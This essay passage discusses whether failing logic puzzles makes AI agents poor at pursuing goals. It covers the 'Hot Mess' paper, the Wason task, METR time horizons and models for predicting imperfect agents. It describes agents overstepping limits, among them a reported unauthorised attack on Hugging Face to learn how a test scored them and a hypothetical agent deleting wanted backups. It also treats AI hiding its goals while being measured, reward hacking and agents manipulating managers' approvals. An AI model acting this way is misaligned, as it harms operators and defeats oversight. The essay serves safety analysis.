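Sohl-Dickstein also recognised that an agent might become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. He suggested measuring effective ability by multiplying an agent's total ability by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies half of an ability of 100 would then have an effective ability of 50, compared with 9 for an agent that applies 90% of an ability of 10.

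### Measuring scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement called error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 100. A model that always outputs 103 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 97 half the time and 103 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its error-incoherence is 1, although each of its answers is also off by 3.

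The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. These were leading models in the summer of 2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them.

The clearest result is that, on every task, models' errors were more scattered on the questions they reasoned about longest. This could simply be because those questions were harder, but the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, even though both were right about equally often.

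The effect of model size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence fell as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest ones, it stayed the same or rose slightly, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

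Some of this scatter is easy to remove by averaging several independent answers, which divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. A model with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15 scores 0.75, because variance makes up three quarters of its total error. Averaging 15 answers lowers the variance to 0.01 and the score to about 0.17. But an AI that acts in the world often cannot undo an action and try again, so its random errors may build up.

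*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal. An online summary of the paper compares such failures to industrial accidents, with the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The summary also argues that language models don't naturally pursue goals, so developers have to train them to do so, and that this won't necessarily get easier as models get larger.

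### Can a better model be more incoherent?

A post on LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. (Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the research programme behind the paper.) The measure is a ratio, so it can rise while a model gets better in every way:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
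|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Better model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The better model has a fifth as much error, and its answers also vary less. It scores higher only because so little of its error is bias. If it had a harmful goal, it would probably pursue it more reliably than the weaker model. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0.

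Variation is not always a fault. One reader pointed out that the best strategy in some games is random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, but a measure of how much her play varies from game to game could make her look incoherent.

One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and said a revision was under way. The current summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The critic accepted that the researchers could honestly have reported a link between longer tasks and more scattered errors.

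Another reader defended the paper's relevance, arguing that a very capable AI with the wrong goal would probably make the same mistake repeatedly, which would appear as bias. The reader therefore took the finding of mostly variance as some evidence that models tend to learn the right goal before they learn to achieve it reliably. The critic was not persuaded, because an AI hiding its goals would behave well whenever anyone measured it, and its few visible errors might look random.

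The measure doesn't test for circular preferences, so it provides little evidence about coherence as the theorems define it. It also needs a right answer to compare with, and in these experiments the researchers believed that developers had trained the models towards the right targets. They warn that when the training target is wrong, the bias it causes may come to dominate as models improve. In that case, a more capable model's errors would be more consistent.

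## Does failing at logic puzzles make an AI bad at pursuing goals?

Solving a puzzle is different from getting something done in the world, so it takes separate evidence to show that a system that makes mistakes in logic will not be very effective at pursuing goals. People who cite the puzzle failures often infer this from them, and conclude that the system's goals need not worry us much. Psychologists can supply some of the missing evidence, since they have spent sixty years giving people a short logic puzzle that most of them fail.

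### The four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised his selection task in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and asks participants which cards they must turn over to check this.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 5 of the 128 students to whom Wason first gave the problem got it right. Of the students, 46% chose A and 4, and another 33% chose only the A. Wason also found it surprisingly hard to convince people of their mistake. Some turned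 over the 7, found an A, and still insisted that they hadn't needed to choose the 7.

Mathematical training helps people less than one might expect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite research in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time. So people, like language models, can prove theorems and still fail short puzzles.

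The task becomes easier if the rule is familiar. Suppose the cards stand for four people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people now correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

Even so, many people get familiar versions wrong. *The role of personality, authoritarianism and cognition*, a study of British voters, included a version about a social rule. The share who solved it seems to have ranged from 33% of Leave voters aged 55 and over to 74% of Remain voters aged 18 to 34. Some everyday rules don't help. When Lampinen and colleagues tested people on a mix of realistic and arbitrary rules, the group as a whole did not clearly beat chance, even with a bonus for good answers. Participants had to pick exactly two cards, so a random choice had a one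 in six chance of being right. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did beat chance, but only on the realistic rules.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Wason thought that people look for cards that could confirm the rule and neglect those that could refute it. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that people evolved a special ability to catch cheats, which would explain why rules about who may drink alcohol are easier. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that the usual answer comes from a strategy that works well outside the laboratory.

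We can see the appeal of their idea by imagining a party with 1,000 guests, of whom 10 ate oysters and 20 fell ill. We want to know whether everyone who ate the oysters fell ill. If so, half of the ill guests ate them. If the oysters were unrelated to the illness, only about 1% of the ill guests did. We therefore learn much more by asking an ill guest what she ate than by asking a healthy one, because the chance that a healthy guest ate oysters is zero in the first case and about 1% in the second.

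The ill guest corresponds to the 4 and the healthy guest to the 7, so choosing the 4 is often a sensible way to investigate a general rule about rare events. It is still the wrong answer to Wason's question, which was about only four cards. But if Oaksford and Chater are right, people fail the puzzle because of a habit that helps them find things out elsewhere.

### Do such mistakes show that people are irrational?

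Wason's task became part of a larger dispute about human rationality. From the 1970s, Kahneman, Tversky and others reported many problems on which most people break the rules of logic or probability, including the one about Linda the bank teller. Many readers took this research, known as the heuristics-and-biases tradition, to show that people are systematically irrational.

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that any experiment could show that people are irrational. His paper *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1981, with commentaries by Kahneman, Tversky, Wason and many others. Cohen argued that our standards of good reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions. He thought that any account of how people reason when nothing interferes must rest on the same intuitions, so it cannot conflict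 with those standards. On this view, a wrong answer in the laboratory is a lapse in performance, like a fluent speaker's slip of the tongue, and doesn't show that the person lacks the underlying ability.

The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that such arguments fail because people could reflect on a bad rule of inference and still accept it. A gambler may think carefully about a run of reds at roulette and still conclude that black is due. The people who defended leaving the 7 face down, even after seeing the A behind it, seem to be another example. But one psychologist told the logician Johan van Benthem that everyone he had tested understood and accepted the answer once he explained it. If that is typical, most people have the ability Cohen attributed to them but fail to use it.

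Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues shifted attention to how experimenters present the problems. Suppose that 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a positive result for 10% of women without cancer. Most people, including many doctors, greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is easier to find if we imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, 99 also test positive. So only 8 of the 107 women with positive results, about 7.5%, have cancer.

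Bruckmaier and colleagues report similar effects for other problems. In one study, the share of people who made the Linda mistake fell from 78% to 42% when they estimated probabilities instead of ranking the options. Success rates on a problem about the number of boys born in large and small hospitals have ranged from 0% to 85% across studies. Because results depend so much on presentation, a score on one version of a problem is a poor measure of how well someone reasons.

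Whether or not these mistakes count as irrational, people who make them still pursue complicated goals over many years. Many of the people who build AI would probably choose the 4. The mistakes can do harm, since a doctor who misreads a screening result may badly frighten a healthy patient. But failing the four-card test doesn't show that someone can't run a hospital.

### The same weakness in language models

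Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject of an argument changes how well people judge its logic. Lampinen and colleagues looked for content effects in people and in several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They gave both the same problems, which they had newly written so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

One test asked whether arguments were valid, such as "all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays." This argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students, but its conclusion is believable. People are much more likely to notice a problem when an argument of the same form concludes that some students are professors. In earlier research that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90%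 of the time. The language models had the same bias towards believable conclusions.

The models also did better on realistic versions of the card task than on arbitrary ones, though for two of the five models the difference could have been due to chance. The larger models generally outscored the human participants. People who made mistakes tended to pick the two cards mentioned in the rule, while the models more often made the mistake of picking a card the rule didn't apply to, like the K.

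It is unclear what causes the models' content effects. A model may copy human mistakes in its training text. Or it may learn that believability is a useful guide, even when it has nothing to do with logic, because most of the statements it has to predict are believable. People may rely on believability for a similar reason, since most of the situations they meet are familiar.

These results appeared in July 2024, and the models in the main tests are now very old, though some newer Gemini models showed similar effects. A strong model sometimes did much better on the arbitrary and nonsense versions of the card task when asked to reason step by step, so reasoning models may have far less trouble with them. People also show content effects, so an agent can have them and still be effective.

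### How long a task can an agent finish?

The comparison with people has limits, since an AI might fail puzzles for reasons that also ruin its plans. Tests of AI agents on practical tasks are more direct evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives them software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model can run.

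METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025). On these figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but they are still dozens of times longer than GPT-4's. Over the same period, models kept failing long logic puzzles when they had to answer directly.

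METR's most recent figures are much less certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but said it could not reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. It also said that its June figures, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust. We can be fairly confident that the best agents can do some tasks that take a person a full working day or more, but we don't know how much longer those tasks can be.

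Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs, so METR calculates an 80% horizon as well, which is always shorter. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, its 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of about 103 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than five minutes.

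The gap widens if some tasks are much harder for the agent than others that take people equally long. In an extreme case, an agent that always completed half the tasks of every length and always failed the other half would have no 80% horizon. However, the 80% horizon has been growing too. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that it was doubling about every 4.2 months.

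### When small mistakes stop an agent

The argument that failing at logic puzzles makes an AI bad at pursuing goals is strongest for long tasks. If an agent never notices its mistakes, they accumulate over a long project just as they do in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. And if its errors are random, as the hot mess thesis predicts, it may drift from its goal before it does anything important.

In practice, unreliability has kept agents dependent on people. OpenAI's research agents needed a person to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An agent that needs help several times a day will have trouble pursuing a goal that its helpers oppose, because they can stop helping.

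Some puzzles also test the ability to learn new things, which agents clearly need. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence as this ability in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, and the ARC puzzles are meant to test it. He said AI systems could pass graduate exams but could not generalise as people do, and he called this "spiky intelligence". An agent that cannot learn a new rule from a few examples will probably struggle when its plan leads to an unfamiliar situation.

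When Kamradt gave the interview, no AI had completed a single level of the games that became ARC-AGI-3. These games test exploration, planning and learning, so failing them was better evidence of poor goal pursuit than failing a riddle. But GPT-6 Astra's scores in September made that evidence outdated. People also get ARC puzzles wrong, and the average person scored 66% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. Still, at least one person in a group of five to ten got each question right.

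Content effects are another reason to worry about unfamiliar situations. A model that reasons well about ordinary offices but badly about surprising facts may work smoothly for months, then fail when something unexpected happens. Tests on routine tasks would not reveal this weakness.

### When they don't

Someone solving a puzzle usually gets one answer and is judged on it alone, while an agent at work can often try things and look at the results. Wason's task is hard because the participant has to decide in advance which cards matter. Someone allowed to turn over all four can check the rule without understanding the logic, and makes only two unnecessary turns. With a million cards, understanding the logic would save a lot of work, but a computer program could still check every card in a moment.

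Retrying can turn an unreliable agent into a fairly reliable one. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the agent can recognise a success, it will succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time and within five attempts about 97% of the time. Programmers work this way when they run their code, read the error message and fix the bug. But retrying wouldn't help the agent in the extreme case above, which always fails the same tasks, and it helps much less if an agent can't tell a good result from a bad one.

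In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, objecting to the research rather than the engineering. An agent can quickly check its engineering by running the program, but it is much harder to check whether research answers an interesting question convincingly. Two cases cannot show how often agents fail at this, but the agents still carried out a long technical project.

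An agent can also achieve many goals despite making mistakes. An investor who makes 1,000 even-money $1 bets and wins 55% of them ends up $100 ahead, even though she loses 450. A company can survive several bad products if one sells well. Mistakes matter far more when they are irreversible or when somebody is watching for them. For example, a single mistake could expose an agent that is working against its overseers' wishes.

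Agents can still keep going in such circumstances. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had kept up an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face for about three days in July, apparently to understand how a test was scoring them.

Whether an agent's errors prevent it from reaching a goal depends on how easily it can detect and undo them, and on how far each one sets it back. A puzzle score measures none of these. It is most informative about tasks like the puzzle, where the agent must get a long series of steps right without feedback.

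### Large effects without efficiency

Some writers on AI risk argue that a system could have enormous effects while making mistakes people can foresee. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, doubted that AI systems must become ever more rational, but thought his doubt should not reassure us much. He imagined AIs like superintelligent humans, with many cognitive biases but enough planning ability to outcompete us anyway.

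Krueger also imagined a system much less like a person. It makes no plans and has no model of the world, but it is so well adapted to conditions on Earth that it spreads everywhere. Such a system would fail every logic puzzle. In the comments he gave the hypothetical example of a "grey goo" that can turn any matter into copies of itself once a minute. If it always had material within reach, a gram of it would outweigh the Earth after 93 doublings, or about an hour and a half. Krueger allowed it a day and admitted that moving the material would be a problem.

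Shah objected that developers are trying to make AI more intelligent, not to make it copy itself as fast as possible. He wrote that many things could outcompete us in principle, but that a possibility should change what he does only if it is specific and likely to arise. He compared Krueger's worry, which he considered less absurd, to the idea that aliens buried a bomb underground that will explode tomorrow.

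Krueger answered that intelligence has many parts, and that an AI might be able to outmanoeuvre people strategically if it were superhuman in many of them, even if these were only a small fraction of the total. It might think much faster than we do and still have serious flaws. This is a better argument than the one about grey goo, because it describes systems that developers are trying to build. But it assumes that the AI's weaknesses fall outside the abilities it needs most, or that its opponents fail to exploit them.

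The commenter who questioned whether Arbital's concept of efficiency was needed made a similar but more general point. The commenter argued that efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects that interest people, but necessary for almost none of them. This was a response to Arbital's claim that corporations are not superintelligences. Arbital notes that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policthat investors had long considered a mistake. The investors foresaw the error, so the company was not efficient relative to them. The error lasted for years partly because the investors could not profit by correcting it themselves.

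The commenter accepted that corporations are inefficient in this sense but thought this had little to do with why people compare them to AI. Despite their visible mistakes, corporations build things no individual could and can pursue aims that conflict with everyone else's. The commenter also thought that assuming an AI is smarter than people in every way makes the safety problem simpler. An AI with uneven abilities could be powerful enough to cause harm yet too bad at predicting people to understand what they want from it.

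The reply on the same page defended efficiency by claiming that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess. This goes too far, since KataGo was superhuman at Go even while the ring strategy could beat it.

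## How can we predict a system that is neither ideal nor random?

An AI that makes foreseeable mistakes can still be effective, so people who work with one or guard against one need a way to predict what it will do. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its monthly costs. The agent finds two ways to save money, but its instructions allow only one change today. It can cancel software licences that nobody uses, saving $20,000 a month, or switch off the servers that store backup copies of the company's data, saving $30,000 a month. The managers would strongly object to losing the backups, but they forgot to mention them. We could predict the agent's choice by treating it as an ideal agent, by treating it as an ideal agent that sometimes makes mistakes, or by studying its training and past behaviour.

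### Treating the system as an ideal agent

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as a cook does roughly when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or batteries, but we would need physics to predict what it would do if somebody filled it with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

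Dennett illustrated the power of this method with a phone call. Mrs Gardner learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. Anybody who hears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but it would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way. The method is much worse at predicting details. We can't use it to predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though we may be able to predict with some confidence that she won't buy shares in utilities today.

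When we take Dennett's intentional stance, we start by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational and "revise downward" when the evidence requires it. In practice, we only need to assume that the agent will draw the conclusions that matter for what it is about to do, so the method does not depend on logical omniscience. But it gives no clear answer when an agent seems to hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett thought that in such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the agent really believes. We have the same problem with a language model that contradicts itself, because we cannot use its belief to predict what it will do if we cannot tell which answer it believes.

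Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* replaces the agent with a time machine connected to an output channel. The machine checks how many paperclips the future would contain after each possible output, then produces the output that leads to the most. It has no intentions, and nobody can persuade it to do otherwise. People who picture a paperclip maximiser as a person may imagine convincing it that it would get more paperclips by trading with humans than by turning them into paperclips. If they picture a time machine instead, they are more likely to ask which option would actually lead to more paperclips.

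Arbital uses the time machine metaphor only to claim that an efficient agent's choices show no bias that we can detect. For example, an observer might correctly say that a chess program from 1985 tended to move its queen, but she could explain a 2015 program's move only by supposing that it improved the chance of winning. The metaphor is not a guide to what a superintelligence can do. A time machine could break a strong encryption key at once by revealing which key worked, and no bounded agent could do that.

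If we apply the metaphor to the company's agent, we should expect it to get rid of the backups, because that leaves the lowest bill. Losing data is a mistake only by the standard of the managers' goals, so they can't rely on the agent to see it as foolish. If the agent knows of a third saving, larger than the other two, we will be wrong about its move but still right about the outcome, which is that the bill will fall by at least $30,000.

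The forecast fails if we are wrong about the agent's goal. If the agent cares about what the managers would have wanted, the same reasoning predicts that it will cancel the licences. The forecast also fails if the agent has a weakness we could have foreseen, such as KataGo's vulnerability to the ring strategy.

Critics of the intentional stance complain that we can apply it to anything. Dennett's example is a lectern, which behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replied that this description doesn't help us predict anything, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to match. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett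 would accept part of this. He held that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. Someone who only wants forecasts can check how well the model fits without deciding whether the system really has goals.

### Adding noise

The usual way to relax the assumption of perfection is to suppose that the agent tends to choose better options but sometimes slips. If U(a) is the utility of option a, the probability that the agent chooses a is

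exp(β × U(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × U(b)) over every option b).

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality because physicists use the same formula for the energies of particles.

With two options one unit apart, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), so the agent picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. If we count $10,000 a month as one unit and assume the agent wants only to lower the bill, these are the chances it switches off the backups. Under the formula, larger mistakes are also rarer than smaller ones. If the two savings differed by only $1,000 a month, an agent with β = 5 would choose the larger one 62% of the time.

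*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives two justifications for the formula. First, the formula gives the most random pattern of choice that achieves a given average utility, so it adds the fewest assumptions about how the agent chooses. Second, it describes an agent that must use energy to find out which option is best.

But the formula gives odd results when options are nearly identical. Suppose the agent can switch off the backup servers in alphabetical order or in reverse order. The formula counts these as separate options, so at β = 1 the chance that the agent switches off the backups rises from 73% to 84%, although nothing important has changed. A model that adds random errors to the utilities before the agent picks the highest, such as the Thurstonian model, can avoid this if it gives both versions the same error.

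MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, used the formula to turn Dennett's idea into a measurement. In their example, a mouse stands between two places where there may be cheese, and it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, so the formula matches the mouse's behaviour when β is about 0.69. They score each prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. The formula's average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, while pure guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because both are equally easy to predict from where the cheese is.

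This measure gives the lectern a score of zero, because a lectern can do only one thing, so no theory about its desires can predict it better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues still have to propose a utility function, or a limited family of them, before they can calculate a score.

### Why systematic errors break the noise model

The noise model treats each error as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. The noise model still predicts with high confidence that she will take B on the fifth day. It assumes that she wants the shortest walk, so it treats her four choices of A as unrelated errors and doesn't use them to update its prediction.

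Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead of single trips. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, so a person who follows a slightly bad one will make the same mistake again. In a simplified version with two routes, suppose that 90% of walkers usually take B, 10% usually take A, and each follows her habit on nine days out of ten. Before we have watched a particular walker, the chance that she takes A tomorrow is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. After she takes A four days in a row, A is almost certainly her habit, and the chance that she takes it on the fifth day is about 90%. A noise model that also started at 18% would still give a chance of 18%.

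They tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup and deliver it. In all three kitchens, neither the noise model nor a model that assumed perfect play predicted the players' next actions better than random guessing. The model of whole policies predicted them nearly as well as a program trained on other people's games, and adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. However, the players were people, not AI systems. The new model also assumes that the player is fairly close to the best policy, so it would probably do badly with a player who had misunderstood the game.

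*Limited or Biased* (2022), which models human investors, similarly separates random errors from systematic departures from the best choice. We can also build a known bias directly into the model, as *Human irrationality* (2021) does for several human tendencies, such as taking the largest immediate reward. This works well for biases we have already identified, but it doesn't reveal others.

Suppose the cost-cutting agent has done ten similar jobs for other companies, and each time it cancelled licences and left the backup servers running. At β = 1, the noise model gives this record a probability of about two in a million. But with the same β and goal, the model still predicts a 73% chance that the agent will shut down the backup servers tomorrow.

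We could conclude instead that we had the goal wrong and that the agent values backups. But perhaps it reads only the first page of a company's accounts, where the licences happen to be listed. Both explanations fit all ten jobs, but they give opposite predictions for a company that lists its servers first. Laidlaw and Dragan draw a similar lesson for researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour. If the noise model cannot explain what people do when we know their goal, we should not trust it to infer an unknown one.

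### Predicting from training and past behaviour

The remaining approach is to start with how developers trained the system and what it has done since, and add goals only where they improve the forecast. This resembles the design stance, except that developers choose the training and not the mechanism it produces, so they have no blueprint like a clockmaker's.

One reason to prefer this approach, given by Richard Ngo, is that coherence is very hard to apply to real behaviour. The theorems are about an agent's preferences at a single moment between gambles with known odds, but we only see actions spread over time, by agents with incomplete information. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later hasn't necessarily contradicted herself, because the two offers differ. By the second one, she remembers refusing the first. Even the Californian traveller never returns to exactly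 where she started, since she is now a little older.

We usually ignore such details because people don't care about them, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore them. We also have to guess what the agent believes, and almost any action makes sense given strange enough beliefs. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, which is more openly a matter of judgement.

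One reply to Shah tries to repair the idea by grouping outcomes according to differences that might matter to people or to any process that shapes an AI. Nobody cares about the exact pattern in which a robot twitches, so all the patterns count as one outcome. The robot then no longer counts as maximising a preference for its own pattern, and the claim that well-optimised agents look coherent has some content again. Shah objected that the forecast then rests mostly on facts about how people build AI, and the theorems add little.

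Another critic attacked the assumption of what he called "strong coherence", that a system's choices are well described as maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function. No known animal is like this. Evolution favoured creatures that left many descendants, but the creatures it produced value play, friendship and safety for their own sake, and to different degrees in different situations. The critic expects trained AI to be similar. He thinks training strengthens whatever influences on a decision led to good scores in the past, and the system keeps applying them in situations that seem alike. He described all this as speculation and said he had low confidence in it.

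His opponents replied, much as Omohundro had argued, that a sufficiently intelligent system would make this mix of influences coherent. He answered that this assumes its conclusion, because an agent whose values change with the situation may not want to make them permanent. He said he would not take a pill that turned him into a maximiser of one simple utility function.

Others pointed out that such an agent could build a maximiser without changing itself, much as people are now building machines unlike themselves. The critic doubted that anybody could deliberately build one, since the only known way to make very capable systems is to train them. One reader thought that an agent could come close by putting an existing system inside a loop that proposes plans, scores them and carries out the best. This weakens the critic's position, because developers can add such a loop whether or not training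 would have produced it.

The size of the remaining incoherence also matters. A superintelligence might fall short of the ideal by so little that only a perfect reasoner could detect it, and we would then do best to treat it as coherent. The critic's examples show that people and animals are far from the ideal, but they don't show how far a more capable machine would be.

Using this approach, we would predict that the company's agent will cancel the licences, as it did in the ten earlier jobs. A longer record would be stronger evidence. An agent that switched off the backups in a quarter of its jobs would still get through ten without doing so about 6% of the time. After 300 jobs in which the agent left the backups on, we could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. A single answer is especially weak evidence when a system's behaviour varies. *The Hot Mess of AI* includes an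 example in which Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

A long record can mislead us too, if the next job differs from the earlier ones in a way that matters. Knowing how the agent was trained may help us predict what it will do then. If human raters marked it down whenever it disrupted a service, we have some reason to expect it to spare the backups even when the servers come first in the accounts. A reward based only on the money saved would give us no such reason. We can also test the two explanations of its record directly by giving it copies of the accounts with the pages in a different order.

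The methods can support each other. If we ask what an ideal agent would do, we notice a risk to the backups that ten uneventful jobs would not have revealed. We can then use the agent's record to make a first estimate of how likely it is to touch them.

### What each mistake costs

A company that assumes its agent is perfect will focus on giving it the right goal. It may rewrite the instructions until the best way to follow them is also what the managers want, but overlook the risk that the agent deletes the wrong folder by mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* raises the same concern about safety research. If advanced systems fail mostly through scattered errors, researchers should put more effort into preventing unpredictable accidents and less into defending against a machine that steadily pursues its own goal. The critic of strong coherence goes further and expects most safety work on ideal agents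 to be useless for real ones.

It isn't clear how many people make this mistake. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* rejected the claim that most work on AI risk assumes AI will be less messy than people, and was planning for AI about as messy as humans, at least at first.

The opposite mistake is to rely on errors that the next system may not make. Suppose the agent has left the backup servers on only because it cannot read server inventories. Its ten jobs then look like evidence of good judgement. The next version reads the inventories correctly, sees that switching off the backups would save more, and does so. The improvement causes harm because the goal was badly specified, and the old error had kept the agent from acting on it.

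*The Hot Mess of AI* describes this danger by splitting bias into two parts. The first is the gap between a model's average behavior and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. As models improve, the first gap and the random errors should both shrink towards zero, but greater capability does not close the second gap. The paper therefore also recommends more work on badly chosen goals and on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

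Present errors can also disappear quickly. A safeguard adopted when ARC-AGI-3 came out that relied on AI being unable to learn an unfamiliar game would have lasted only about six months. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* do not settle what we should conclude from them. One reader suspected that models' errors become more scattered in long reasoning mainly because the models lose track of earlier text. Another replied that developers will fix this for commercial reasons, so safety researchers are right to concentrate on the problems that would remain.

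Some precautions help whichever forecast is right. If the company keeps a copy of its data that the agent can't access, the data will survive whether the agent deletes the original to save money, deletes it by a random mistake, or is replaced by a new version that reads better. Requiring a manager's approval is less dependable. It would stop most mistakes, but an agent that was very good at lowering the bill might also be very good at writing requests that managers approve.

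Arbital advises against depicting advanced agents as visibly incoherent when we predict their behaviour, but also warns against making their coherence a "load bearing premise" of a safety plan without further safeguards. If a plan relied on incoherence instead, its designers would have to protect the flaw from the agent's training, its attempts to improve itself, and any new agents it builds.
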